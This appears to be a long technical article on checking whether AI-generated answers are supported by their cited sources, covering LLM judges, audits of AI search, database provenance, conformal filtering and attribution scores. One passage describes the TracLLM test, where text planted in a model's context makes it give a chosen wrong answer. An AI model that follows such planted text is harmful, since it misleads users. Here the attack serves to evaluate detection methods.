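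Other tests found judges that were too strict. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted errors in about 60% of the cited claims in a report on 25 subjects. One altered claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum, although it is infinite in the cited textbook. Eight language models then judged whether each source supported its claim. They caught about 86% of the subtlest changes and nearly all of the crudest, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that did have support. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, and the differences in overall accuracy on this task were small enough to be chance.

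The planted errors may have been easier to spot than the mistakes models make on their own. The prompt also told the judges to reject any fact that was missing from the source or unverifiable, which encouraged them to be strict. The study used a single document. Its reference labels came from a panel of six models, including two of the eight judges, and a person reviewed the panel's decisions. The study's error rates therefore shouldn't be applied directly to other material, but they show that a checker can reject almost half of the supported claims while catching most false ones.

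How a layer uses a language model as a judge may also matter. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) made answers progressively more wrong and measured whether the judges' scores fell too. Asking a language model for a score generally worked less well than combining one with an entailment model. In one test of each method, the correlation between error and score was −0.63 for direct scoring with a small model and −0.82 for the combination with a model three times as large, so size may explain part of the gap.

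Average accuracy can also overstate how well a model checks the claims that readers care about most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and labelled each claim for truth and for importance to the question. All six language models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. In the contract case, the end date is the claim that directly answers the question.

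A checker's scores become less reliable when a layer also uses them to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one dataset, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, while recall according to human annotators rose from 74.7% to 79.3%. The human-measured gain was only about half as large because selecting by score favours answers that the checker scored too highly. A company that regenerates answers until they pass should therefore use people or a different checker to evaluate the results.

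### What audits of answer systems have found

In one of the larger audits, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed by hand how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to DW, one of the broadcasters, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

Those percentages are for whole answers, so they look worse than rates per claim. If 11% of claims lack support and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real chance would be lower.

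The 11% figure comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They sent 55,393 trending searches to Google in March and April 2026 and collected the AI-written summaries that appeared above some of the results. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% didn't appear in the text the researchers could retrieve.

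Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much less support in the same Google product in September. They used 3,611 health questions, with a small open model called HallOumi as the judge. After correcting for the judge's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims without a citation.

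Several differences could account for this gap. The health questions averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search, and the two teams used different judges and divided the text differently. HallOumi was also too strict. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 mismatches, people found support that HallOumi had not detected. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this, but 100 statements is a small sample for adjusting the results on thousands. Neither study can show which difference mattered most, so a single "citation accuracy" figure for the product would be misleading.

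Research agents have scored even lower. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports. Nearly all the links from the leading models worked, and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the share of citations that passed a fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Longer searches seemed to lower the pass rate. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, it fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

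These rates are probably too low, because Leung and colleagues used the same checking procedure and found that judges rejected 18% to 47% of supported claims. If a judge wrongly rejects 18% of supported claims and never accepts an unsupported one, a measured rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 61%. Such errors less easily explain why the rates declined with longer searches, unless the judge also became stricter as the reports grew more complex. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar range, with citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across AI search engines and research agents.

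Companies have since replaced many of the models in these audits, but newer models don't reliably do better. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard by the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%.

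### Errors in splitting, searching and judging

Splitting an answer into smaller claims can reveal mistakes that a judge would otherwise miss. In the news summaries, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21. Several of the additional errors were caught because checking one sentence at a time isolated a single wrong detail. The same strictness made the system reject more supported claims on Wikipedia citations, where it accepted 71% of them and the component model accepted 88%. It often rejected claims over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

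A claim can also lose its meaning when software cuts it out of the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer attached citations to the word "novel" and to the title, but none to "three months", the fact the user had asked for. It is unclear what claim the word "novel" expresses by itself, and a score averaged over the citations would give the answer credit for repeating the question.

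Even deciding which claim a citation belongs to takes some guesswork. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often cite this way, but if one of those sentences came from somewhere else, the citation fails the check for a claim it may never have been meant to cover.

The search for candidate passages also introduces errors. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation attached to a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the setting. Many other claims had support from a source cited elsewhere in the answer, or from a search result that the answer never cited. Claims with no support in any of these places were less accurate on average. A layer that checks only the attached citation would reject claims supported elsewhere. If the layer has logged the full context,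 it can search there too and correct the citation, but this wouldn't show whether the model had used the passage.

Searching for support only after the model has answered from memory works poorly. Gao and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, attaching the best match from 100 retrieved passages to each sentence. Citation recall on one dataset was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT had five passages in its prompt and chose the citations itself. Many of the sentences written from memory were correct but didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for the search to match them.

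Some claims can't be checked because the relevant text is missing. Agnoli and colleagues identified 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175, since some had no citation and some cited pages couldn't be recovered. They set a statement aside when the readable pages didn't support it and another cited page was missing. Xu and colleagues instead counted a claim as unsupported if they couldn't find it in the retrievable text. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to different rates of unsupported claims.

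Finally, two judges can disagree about the same evidence. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models made to real biomedical records. The cited papers fully supported 37.4% of the claims and partly supported 46.7%. One judge, a GLM model, found that 15.9% of the citations pointed to the wrong paper, while Claude Opus put that share at 10.6%. Checking that a link works or that an identifier exists doesn't catch a citation to the wrong paper.

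In a system with several agents, an error may enter long before the final check. Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences back through the agents' messages. In AI-Q, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had adequate support, and 84.7% of the errors began with the agent that assembled the final report. Most of that agent's errors were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source, but about three in ten were invented content. In TrajectoryKit, a smaller system, only 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation had adequate support. It most often failed by attaching an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

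These distinctions matter for repairs because the layer can restore a citation that a supported sentence has lost, but an invented statistic has no source to cite. For AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researchers' notes with passages copied from the sources, and recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the model not to use uncited information had about the same effect. The standard errors were around four points, so neither improvement is certain. Their tracing method also matched human labels in only 76% of cases.

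Even a perfect judge would not show whether a supported claim is true. Wallat and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can correctly cite a document that contains false information. An unsigned extension in B would lead to this kind of error. Agnoli and colleagues also graded Google's health summaries against criteria written by physicians, and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements. The judge's errors may have hidden a weak relationship, but there is no evidence here that support can be used as a measure of accuracy.

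### Answers that a database computes

Many business questions concern data that a company keeps in tables. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes converting the tables to text and placing them in the model's context. The model then does the calculation, and the layer again has to assess whether the text supports the result. Alternatively, the model can translate the question into a query, in a language such as SQL, for the database to run. Ordinary software then does the calculation, and the layer can trace it exactly.

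Suppose the contract database contains these three rows, each with a label:

| Label | Table | Content |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Terms | The contract starts on 1 January 2025 and runs for three years |
| *b* | Extensions | The contract runs for one more year |
| *c* | Stated end dates | The contract ends on 31 December 2028 |

The model writes a query that finds the end date in two ways. It looks up the stated date and also calculates the date by joining the term with the extension. Both give 31 December 2028, so the database merges them into one result.

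*Why-provenance* lists the sets of rows from which the query can produce the result. Here it is {{*c*}, {*a*, *b*}}, meaning that either *c* alone or *a* and *b* together are enough.

A *provenance polynomial* records the same information as a formula. Whenever the query joins rows, it multiplies their labels, because it needs all of them. Whenever different routes lead to the same result, it adds them, because any one is enough. The contract answer therefore has the provenance

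*c* + *a*·*b*.

This formula keeps both routes to the answer, whereas under ALCE's precision score *a* and *b* count as irrelevant when *c* is also there. The layer can use the formula to answer further questions without running the query again. To check whether the answer would remain if the email's row were deleted, the layer sets *c* to 0 and the other labels to 1. The formula gives 0 + 1·1 = 1, so the answer remains. Setting both *b* and *c* to 0 gives 0, so the answer disappears. With all three labels at 1, the result is 2, the number of ways to derive the answer.

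The company could also rate its sources, say 3 for the contract, 2 for the amendment and 1 for the email. A joint derivation is only as good as its weakest part, so multiplication becomes "take the lower rating". Between alternatives, the layer can rely on the better one, so addition becomes "take the higher rating". The contract and amendment together get 2, the lower of their ratings. The email alone gets 1, so the answer gets 2, the higher of the two results.

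The polynomial also keeps details that why-provenance drops. If one derivation used row *a* twice, the polynomial would contain *a*², while the why-provenance set would list *a* once. The basic version covers queries that filter, join and merge rows, but totals and averages need an extended version. Queries that depend on something being absent, such as "contracts without a termination notice", also need an extended version because there is no row to label.

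The layer can guarantee that these rows, under this query, produced this result. The guarantee assumes that the database software works correctly and that the company has kept the rows as they were at the time. It doesn't depend on which model wrote the query, because the database runs the same query the same way regardless. The model still turns the result into a sentence for the manager, but ordinary code can check that the date in the sentence matches the date in the result.

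Lin and colleagues mention an important exception. Some databases now let a query call a language model, for example to extract a date from a column of free text. The trace can still identify the row passed to the model, but it can't show which words in that row led to the date. For that step, the layer needs a quotation or an entailment check.

The query may also fail to express the question. If the model ignored extensions and queried only the first table, the database would return 31 December 2027 with the provenance *a*. The answer would be wrong even though the trace was exact. The manager might also have wanted the last day for giving notice, which none of these tables contains. Showing the query in plain language could help, as could testing it on contracts whose end dates the company already knows. A second model could compare the query with the question, but the layer would then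 be subject to that model's error rate.

Tracing does help when sources disagree. If the email had given 30 November 2028, the query would have returned two dates, one with provenance *c* and the other with *a*·*b*. The layer could show the manager both dates and the sources for each.

But agreement between two routes doesn't make the answer true. For the unsigned extension, rows *b* and *c* both come from the same draft. The formula *c* + *a*·*b* appears to give two independent derivations, and deleting *b* would leave the answer in place. If the company had recorded where the email's date came from, the layer could replace *c* with *b*. The formula would then be *b* + *a*·*b*, and setting *b* to 0 would remove the answer.

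## Limiting the rate of unsupported claims statistically

A checker gives each claim a score, and the layer needs a cutoff for which claims to show. GauntletScore was nearly always right about the claims that two models both confidently accepted, but that doesn't establish how often it would be right about another company's contracts. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which sets the cutoff so that the error rate has a provable limit. The method treats the model as a black box and needs only the text of the answers, a score for each claim, and a set of answers with labelled claims.

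### Setting the threshold

The company first builds a calibration set of past questions and the assistant's answers, in which someone has labelled every claim as supported or unsupported. A program also scores each claim, for instance with an entailment model. Mohri and Hashimoto got good results by having GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counting how many of the new answers agreed with the claim.

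Suppose one calibration answer contains these four claims:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The contract starts on 1 January 2025 | 0.95 | Supported |
| The first term is three years | 0.88 | Supported |
| The contract renews automatically | 0.64 | Unsupported |
| The contract ends on 31 December 2028 | 0.55 | Supported |

If the layer shows only claims that score above a threshold, the lowest threshold that removes the unsupported claim is 0.64. This also removes the end date, which is supported but scored low. In general, an answer's value *V* is the highest score among its unsupported claims. If the answer has no unsupported claims, any threshold works, and *V* is minus infinity.

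The company then chooses α, the share of answers that may contain an unsupported claim. With *n* calibration answers, the layer sorts their values and takes the *k*th smallest as its threshold, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For *n* = 99 and α = 0.10, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value. The layer applies it to every new answer. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, then

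P(every claim shown has support) ≥ 1 − α.

The 100 cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, so any of them could just as easily have been the new one. Cases meet this condition if their questions are drawn at random from one stream and answered by one unchanged system.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses only ranks. If there are no ties among the new answer's value and the 99 calibration values, exchangeability makes the new value equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 lowest, which has a probability of 90/100. In that case, no unsupported claim in the new answer scores above the threshold, so the filter removes them all. Ties can only raise the probability. Without ties, Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), or 91% here, so the filter is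 not much stricter than the company asked for.

The guarantee does not depend on how good the scores are. Even random scores would provide it, but the layer would have to delete far more supported claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) states that validity alone does not determine how many claims remain.

The calibration set needs at least 9 labelled answers for a 90% target, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and the layer has to delete every claim. The guarantee covers only the claims that pass the filter. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 merge these claims back into prose and told it not to add anything, but the theorem assumes that GPT-4 complied. A layer can avoid this assumption by showing the claims as a list.

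### What the 90% refers to

The 90% guarantee is an average over cases, not necessarily the chance that the answer on the manager's screen has full support. Suppose 80% of the company's questions are simple lookups, and the filtered answers to these have full support 98% of the time. The other 20%, including the manager's, require a calculation with dates, and for these the figure is 58%. The average is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, so the layer meets its target even though 42% of the answers that require a calculation with dates contain an unsupported claim.

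*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) reports this kind of gap in short biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, and filtered biographies of obscure subjects were much less reliable.

The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a company usually labels one set and keeps using it. If the 99 cases are independent draws, there is about a 6% chance that the resulting threshold succeeds less than 85% of the time in the long run. Smaller sets are riskier. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers in half at random, and the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because there were only 25 answers to test on.

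A claim is "supported" if it meets the definition used to label the data. The theorem works with any definition, including the verdicts of an automated checker. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand with the help of Google and counted subjective statements as acceptable. For medical questions, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare each claim with a reference answer, often one written by another language model. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if a factuality function, such as an entailment model, scores it above a chosen cutoff.

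If the calibration set is labelled by a checker that misses a quarter of unsupported claims, the layer can guarantee only that this checker would accept the claims shown. Even perfect labels wouldn't help with the unsigned extension in source B, because they record whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

### How much of the answer survives

The filter can only delete text, and an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. A company could therefore meet a 90% target by deleting nine answers in ten at random and showing the rest unchecked. Whether the method is useful depends on how much supported text it keeps.

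In the original tests, which used 50 questions each, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of answers without a false or unverifiable claim from under a third to about 80% on GPT-4's biographies, while keeping around half of the claims. Removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points on questions people had typed into Google, and removing a tenth raised it by about as much on maths problems.

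Later tests on retrieval systems found a higher cost. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, let GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia up to three times per question, write an answer and split it into claims. They then filtered the claims, using 30 answers for calibration and 30 for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits:

| Question set | Target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with any claim left |
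|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

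On Natural Questions, the 90% target left about half of the answers empty. Of the answers users would see, 85% were fully supported. The theorem still holds because it counts the empty answers too, but a company that used this result to advertise "90% reliable answers" would mislead its customers. The percentages also depend on GPT-6 Luna's labels for its own claims.

The results were worse in Rehman and Yeh's *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which tested GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model in a system that searches in several steps. At the 95% target, the system kept between 4% and 31% of claims. For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 65% to 10%. Among non-empty answers, the fully supported share rose only from 70% to 72%, so the system met the stricter target almost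 entirely by returning empty answers.

Some of this loss probably comes from the small calibration sets. With 30 answers and a 95% target, *k* is 30, so the threshold is the highest of the 30 values, and a single unsupported claim with a high score can set it. The scoring method may be a bigger problem. Both studies scored each claim by multiplying a passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, using the passage with the highest product. A claim with the wrong year resembles a passage about as closely as a claim with the right one, so a threshold high enough to remove the wrong year will often remove the right one too.

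Better scores help, and small models can produce them. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, small entailment models matched or outperformed language models prompted for a confidence score, using less than a hundredth of the computation. At strict targets, though, every scoring method kept few of the true claims. Cherian and colleagues trained a combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible, which raised average retention on medical questions from 24% to 39% at a 90% target.

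Cherian and colleagues also relaxed the target where necessary. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote four sentences on how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly all of them. The adaptive method kept almost the whole answer and attached a probability of 63%. The company can't simply lower the target whenever it dislikes a filtered answer, because the ordinary proof assumes a fixed error level α. Cherian and colleagues instead learn the level from separate data and calibrate it, so that among similar questions, answers marked 60% to 65% are fully supported about 60% to 65% of the time. Showing the answer with its probability is more honest than showing nothing, but a reader may not know what to do with medical advice that has a 37% chance of containing something unsupported.

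### Guarantees for groups of questions

No method can close the gap between easy and hard questions by guaranteeing 90% on each individual question, unless it makes strong assumptions about the data or gives uninformative answers. Cherian and colleagues instead guarantee the rate within groups chosen in advance, such as medical topics or ranges of page popularity. On the biographies, this kept the error rate near the target for both obscure and famous subjects, because the filter removed more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) similarly replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the input.

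For the contract assistant, "questions that require a calculation" would be a sensible group. But the company has to think of the group beforehand and label enough examples from it, and the guarantee still holds only on average within the group.

### Answers that reason in steps

Filtering claims one by one can also break an argument. Suppose the assistant writes that the first term ends on 31 December 2027, that the amendment adds a year, and that the contract therefore ends on 31 December 2028. If the claim about the amendment gets a low score, the filter deletes it and leaves a conclusion that doesn't follow from the remaining text.

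*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires each remaining claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which, and the filter removes a claim if anything it depends on is missing. Calibration then finds the threshold at which the remaining argument as a whole meets this requirement. On competition maths problems, the method achieved 90% factuality under the stricter definition and kept close to 80% of the claims.

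This works best when the answer is an argument. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs made no sense and some contained cycles. GPT-4o also struggled with long solutions. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which extends the idea to scientific writing, notes that the true dependencies between claims may be unavailable in practice.

### Why a change requires new calibration

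The threshold comes from the scores of one system's unsupported claims. Suppose it is 0.70 because, in 90 of the 99 calibration answers, no unsupported claim scored higher. If the company then switches to a model whose mistakes are more plausible and often score 0.80, the filter lets those mistakes through. If only 75% of the new model's answers have no unsupported claim scoring above 0.70, the success rate is 75%, even if the old calibration guaranteed a higher rate.

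The guarantee can also fail when the prompt changes, even if the model stays the same. If a new prompt makes answers longer, each answer contains more claims, so it is more likely that at least one unsupported claim scores above 0.70. Adding documents can cause the same problem. If the company adds a folder of old drafts, a claim taken from the wrong draft may score very well. In all these cases, the new answers are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the argument from ranks doesn't apply.

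In Rehman and Yeh's study, GPT-6 Luna chose its own searches. The proof still applies to a system this complicated if the same procedure handles the calibration questions and the new ones. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to select retrieved passages and warns that exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up.

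Chen and colleagues tested keeping an old calibration set after switching models. They filtered answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a threshold based on 50 labelled GPT-4 answers. Factuality fell below strict targets, most clearly on maths problems. Calibrating on Qwen's own answers avoided this. However, people labelled the GPT-4 answers and GPT-5 nano labelled Qwen's, so the different labellers may explain part of the gap. Filtering with some entailment scores still met the targets under the old calibration, but it kept few true claims, and the advantage wasn't consistent across other models.

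Even changing a model's settings can break a conformal guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the conformal method returns a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. The study kept the models and questions fixed and varied only the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. On one hard benchmark, averaged over eight small models, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration and 63.9% when they didn't. With the worst choice of calibration settings, the average was 50.8%. The effect was much weaker on some other benchmarks. In some cases, the mismatch made the sets include the right answer more often than required, so a company can't correct for it with a fixed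 safety margin. Filtering claims is a different task, but it also assumes that the conditions in use match those during calibration.

Two methods can reduce the need for new labels. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new question, which helps when users start asking about different subjects. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate separately for each setting and use the most cautious threshold. This restored the target rate in nearly all their tests but made the sets of options larger. It also covers only settings that the company has already tested, so it doesn't cover newly released models.

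After switching models, the company has to run the new system on a sample of questions and label the claims in its answers. It can reuse the old questions if users still ask similar ones, but not the old labels, because they apply to claims the old model wrote. A company that adopted each of OpenAI's five recent models would have needed five new sets of labels in under two months. If it uses a model name such as "chat-latest", it may not know when the model has changed and new labels are needed.

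Recalibrating the filter restores the target rate, but the answers may be less useful. Chen and colleagues replaced a quarter of the true claims in their test answers with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped well below the target. When they put the same proportion of false claims into the calibration set, the filter met its target again, but it left many more answers empty because the scores couldn't separate the false claims from the true ones.

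## Measuring a source's influence by removing it

A calibrated filter limits how many unsupported claims reach the manager, but it doesn't show which sources the model relied on. To find that out, the layer has to run experiments, such as sending the request again without the email and checking whether the answer changes. Most methods turn the results into an attribution score for each source, a number for how much that source affected the answer. There are several formulas for the score, and they can give very different numbers for the same experiments.

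All of them start from a value function *v*(*S*), which measures how well the model reproduces its original answer when the context contains only the sources in the set *S*. The instructions and the question stay in place. In the simplest version, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the model gives the same date and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model answers "31 December 2028" whenever it has the email, and also whenever it has both A and B:

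| Sources in the context | *v* |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

### Removing one source at a time

The leave-one-out score of source *i* is the drop in *v* when the layer deletes only that source:

LOO(*i*) = *v*(all sources) − *v*(all sources except *i*).

This takes one model call per source. In the contract case, A, B and C all score 0, because removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. The zeros are correct, but a reader could easily conclude from them that the model ignored its documents.

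The scores would also be 0 if the model had learned the answer in training and didn't need the documents. The layer can check for this with one more call that sends the question without any sources. If the model still gives the date, it learned the date in training. Here *v* is 0 for the empty context, so the scores must be 0 because the sources can substitute for each other.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested how badly this can hide a source. They planted text in five places in a long context and used different methods to pick the five passages most responsible for the model's answer. Each planted text was enough to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. Only 17% to 34% of the passages picked by leave-one-out contained planted text, depending on the dataset. The figure was 75% to 98% for a method that gave the model each passage alone and measured how likely the wrong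 answer became.

The test suited this second method because each planted text worked without the others. In the contract case, testing each source alone gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, so it misses A and B. Wang and colleagues also planted pairs of texts that worked only together. On these pairs, testing each passage alone with GPT-4o mini found only 14% of the planted passages in one kind of attack and 36% in another.

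### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, takes combinations into account. Imagine that the sources enter the context one at a time in a random order. A source gets the credit if the right date first appears when it arrives. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Source that completes the answer |
|---|---|
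| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

The email completes the answer in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A and B each complete it once and get 1/6. For *n* sources, the general formula is

φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of sources in it. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the sources in *S* arrive before *i*. SHAP, a widely used family of explanation methods, applies this idea to the inputs of machine learning models.

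An exact calculation needs *v* for every subset, which takes 8 calls for three sources and more than a million for twenty. In practice, software samples some orders at random, and each order takes about one call per source. If the layer samples five orders for the contract, A has a 40% chance of getting no credit, compared with 3% for twenty orders.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect. On one dataset, going from 5 orders to 20 raised the share of correctly named passages from 68% to 95%, but it also raised the time per answer from under 8 minutes to 31 minutes on a server with four high-end graphics processors. For a company that rents its model at GPT-6.1 Sol's list price, the input for scoring 50 passages in a context of 20,000 tokens costs about $2 with leave-one-out and about $20 with twenty random orders.

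### Fitting a straight line

LIME, another common method, tries many random subsets and then looks for the weights that best predict the results:

*v*(*S*) ≈ *w*₀ + the sum of *w*ᵢ over the sources *i* in *S*.

The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of source *i*. ContextCite adapts LIME to passages in a language model's context. As Wang and colleagues describe it, ContextCite treats all sampled subsets equally, whereas other versions of LIME can count some subsets more heavily. It also uses a fitting method that pushes small weights to zero, because it assumes that only a few passages matter. It runs 64 trials by default.

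With only three sources, the layer can use all eight subsets and skip pushing the weights towards zero. Each source's weight is then the average of *v* over the subsets that contain it minus the average over those that don't. The date appears with all four subsets that contain the email and with one of the four that don't, so the email's weight is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. For A, the averages are 3/4 and 2/4, so its weight is 1/4. B has the same weight as A.

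The line doesn't fit well. It predicts 1.25 for the full context, although *v* can't exceed 1, and only 0.5 for A and B together, although they are enough to produce the date. Adding up separate weights can't express that A and B each help only when the other is present.

### What each number means

| Method | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does deleting only this source change the answer? |
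| Source alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | Is this source enough by itself? |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | How often does this source complete the answer, if sources arrive in random order? |
| Linear fit | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | How much more often does the answer appear with this source than without it, over all subsets? |

Each row is correct by its own definition. If a screen shows "influence: 0.75" next to the email, the manager can't tell from that number whether deleting the email would change the answer, and in this case it wouldn't. A vendor that displays a score should say what the score measures. The list of subsets of passages that produce the same answer holds more information than any of the scores, so some methods search for a small set of passages that reproduces the answer instead of scoring each passage.

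None of the scores shows whether the model copied the date or calculated it. One model might copy the date from the email and calculate it only when the email is missing. Another might calculate the date from A and B and copy it from the email only when one of them is missing. Both would produce the results in the table of subsets, so every formula would give them the same scores. Deleting sources gives useful evidence of what the answer depends on across different contexts, but it doesn't show what happened in the original run.

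The table of subsets is also an assumption, and a layer has to test it. A and C alone conflict, because A points to the end of 2027 and the email gives 2028. Suppose the model follows the contract and answers 2027. Then *v*(A and C) is 0, which changes the leave-one-out scores to 0, 1, 0 and the Shapley values to 0, 1/2, 1/2. A scores 0 because it completes the answer in one order and spoils it in another. A score of zero can therefore mean that a source had no effect or that its opposite effects cancelled out.

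### Getting more from each call

If the layer can get log-probabilities, it can define *v*(*S*) as the log-probability of the original answer given the sources in *S*. It can then detect small effects that a value of 0 or 1 would miss.

Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use this to choose each trial in the light of the earlier ones. A bandit problem is the problem of deciding which slot machines to play when their payouts are unknown: the player has to try uncertain machines but also use those that seem to pay well. Their method, CAMAB, uses the same linear formula as LIME and starts out uncertain about every weight. It then repeats four steps:

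1. It draws one plausible set of weights at random, given the results so far.
2. It builds a context from the passages whose drawn weights are positive.
3. It calls the model and records the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens.
4. It updates its estimates of the weights.

When the budget runs out, the current estimates become the scores.

Pan and colleagues tested CAMAB with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which they reached through commercial APIs. They used 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. One measure was how similar the answer remained to the original after they removed the passages that scored highest. Lower similarity suggests that the method had found passages that mattered. These are the results for Llama on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, with the top three passages removed:

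| Method | 20 calls | 40 calls | 60 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAB | 0.464 | 0.421 | 0.418 |
| SHAP | 0.598 | 0.471 | 0.444 |
| ContextCite | 0.549 | 0.537 | 0.529 |

CAMAB's advantage over SHAP was large at 20 calls and small at 60. On news summaries, the two were nearly equal from 40 calls on. Pan and colleagues accept that SHAP and ContextCite may give better results when the number of calls is unlimited. They also found that in 78% of 200 HotpotQA questions, CAMAB's top sentence was one that people had marked as evidence, compared with 68% for SHAP.

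When a straight line fits poorly, as it does for the contract, the best weights depend on which subsets are used to fit it. Because CAMAB concentrates on promising subsets, its scores for A, B and C need not approach 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, however many calls it makes.

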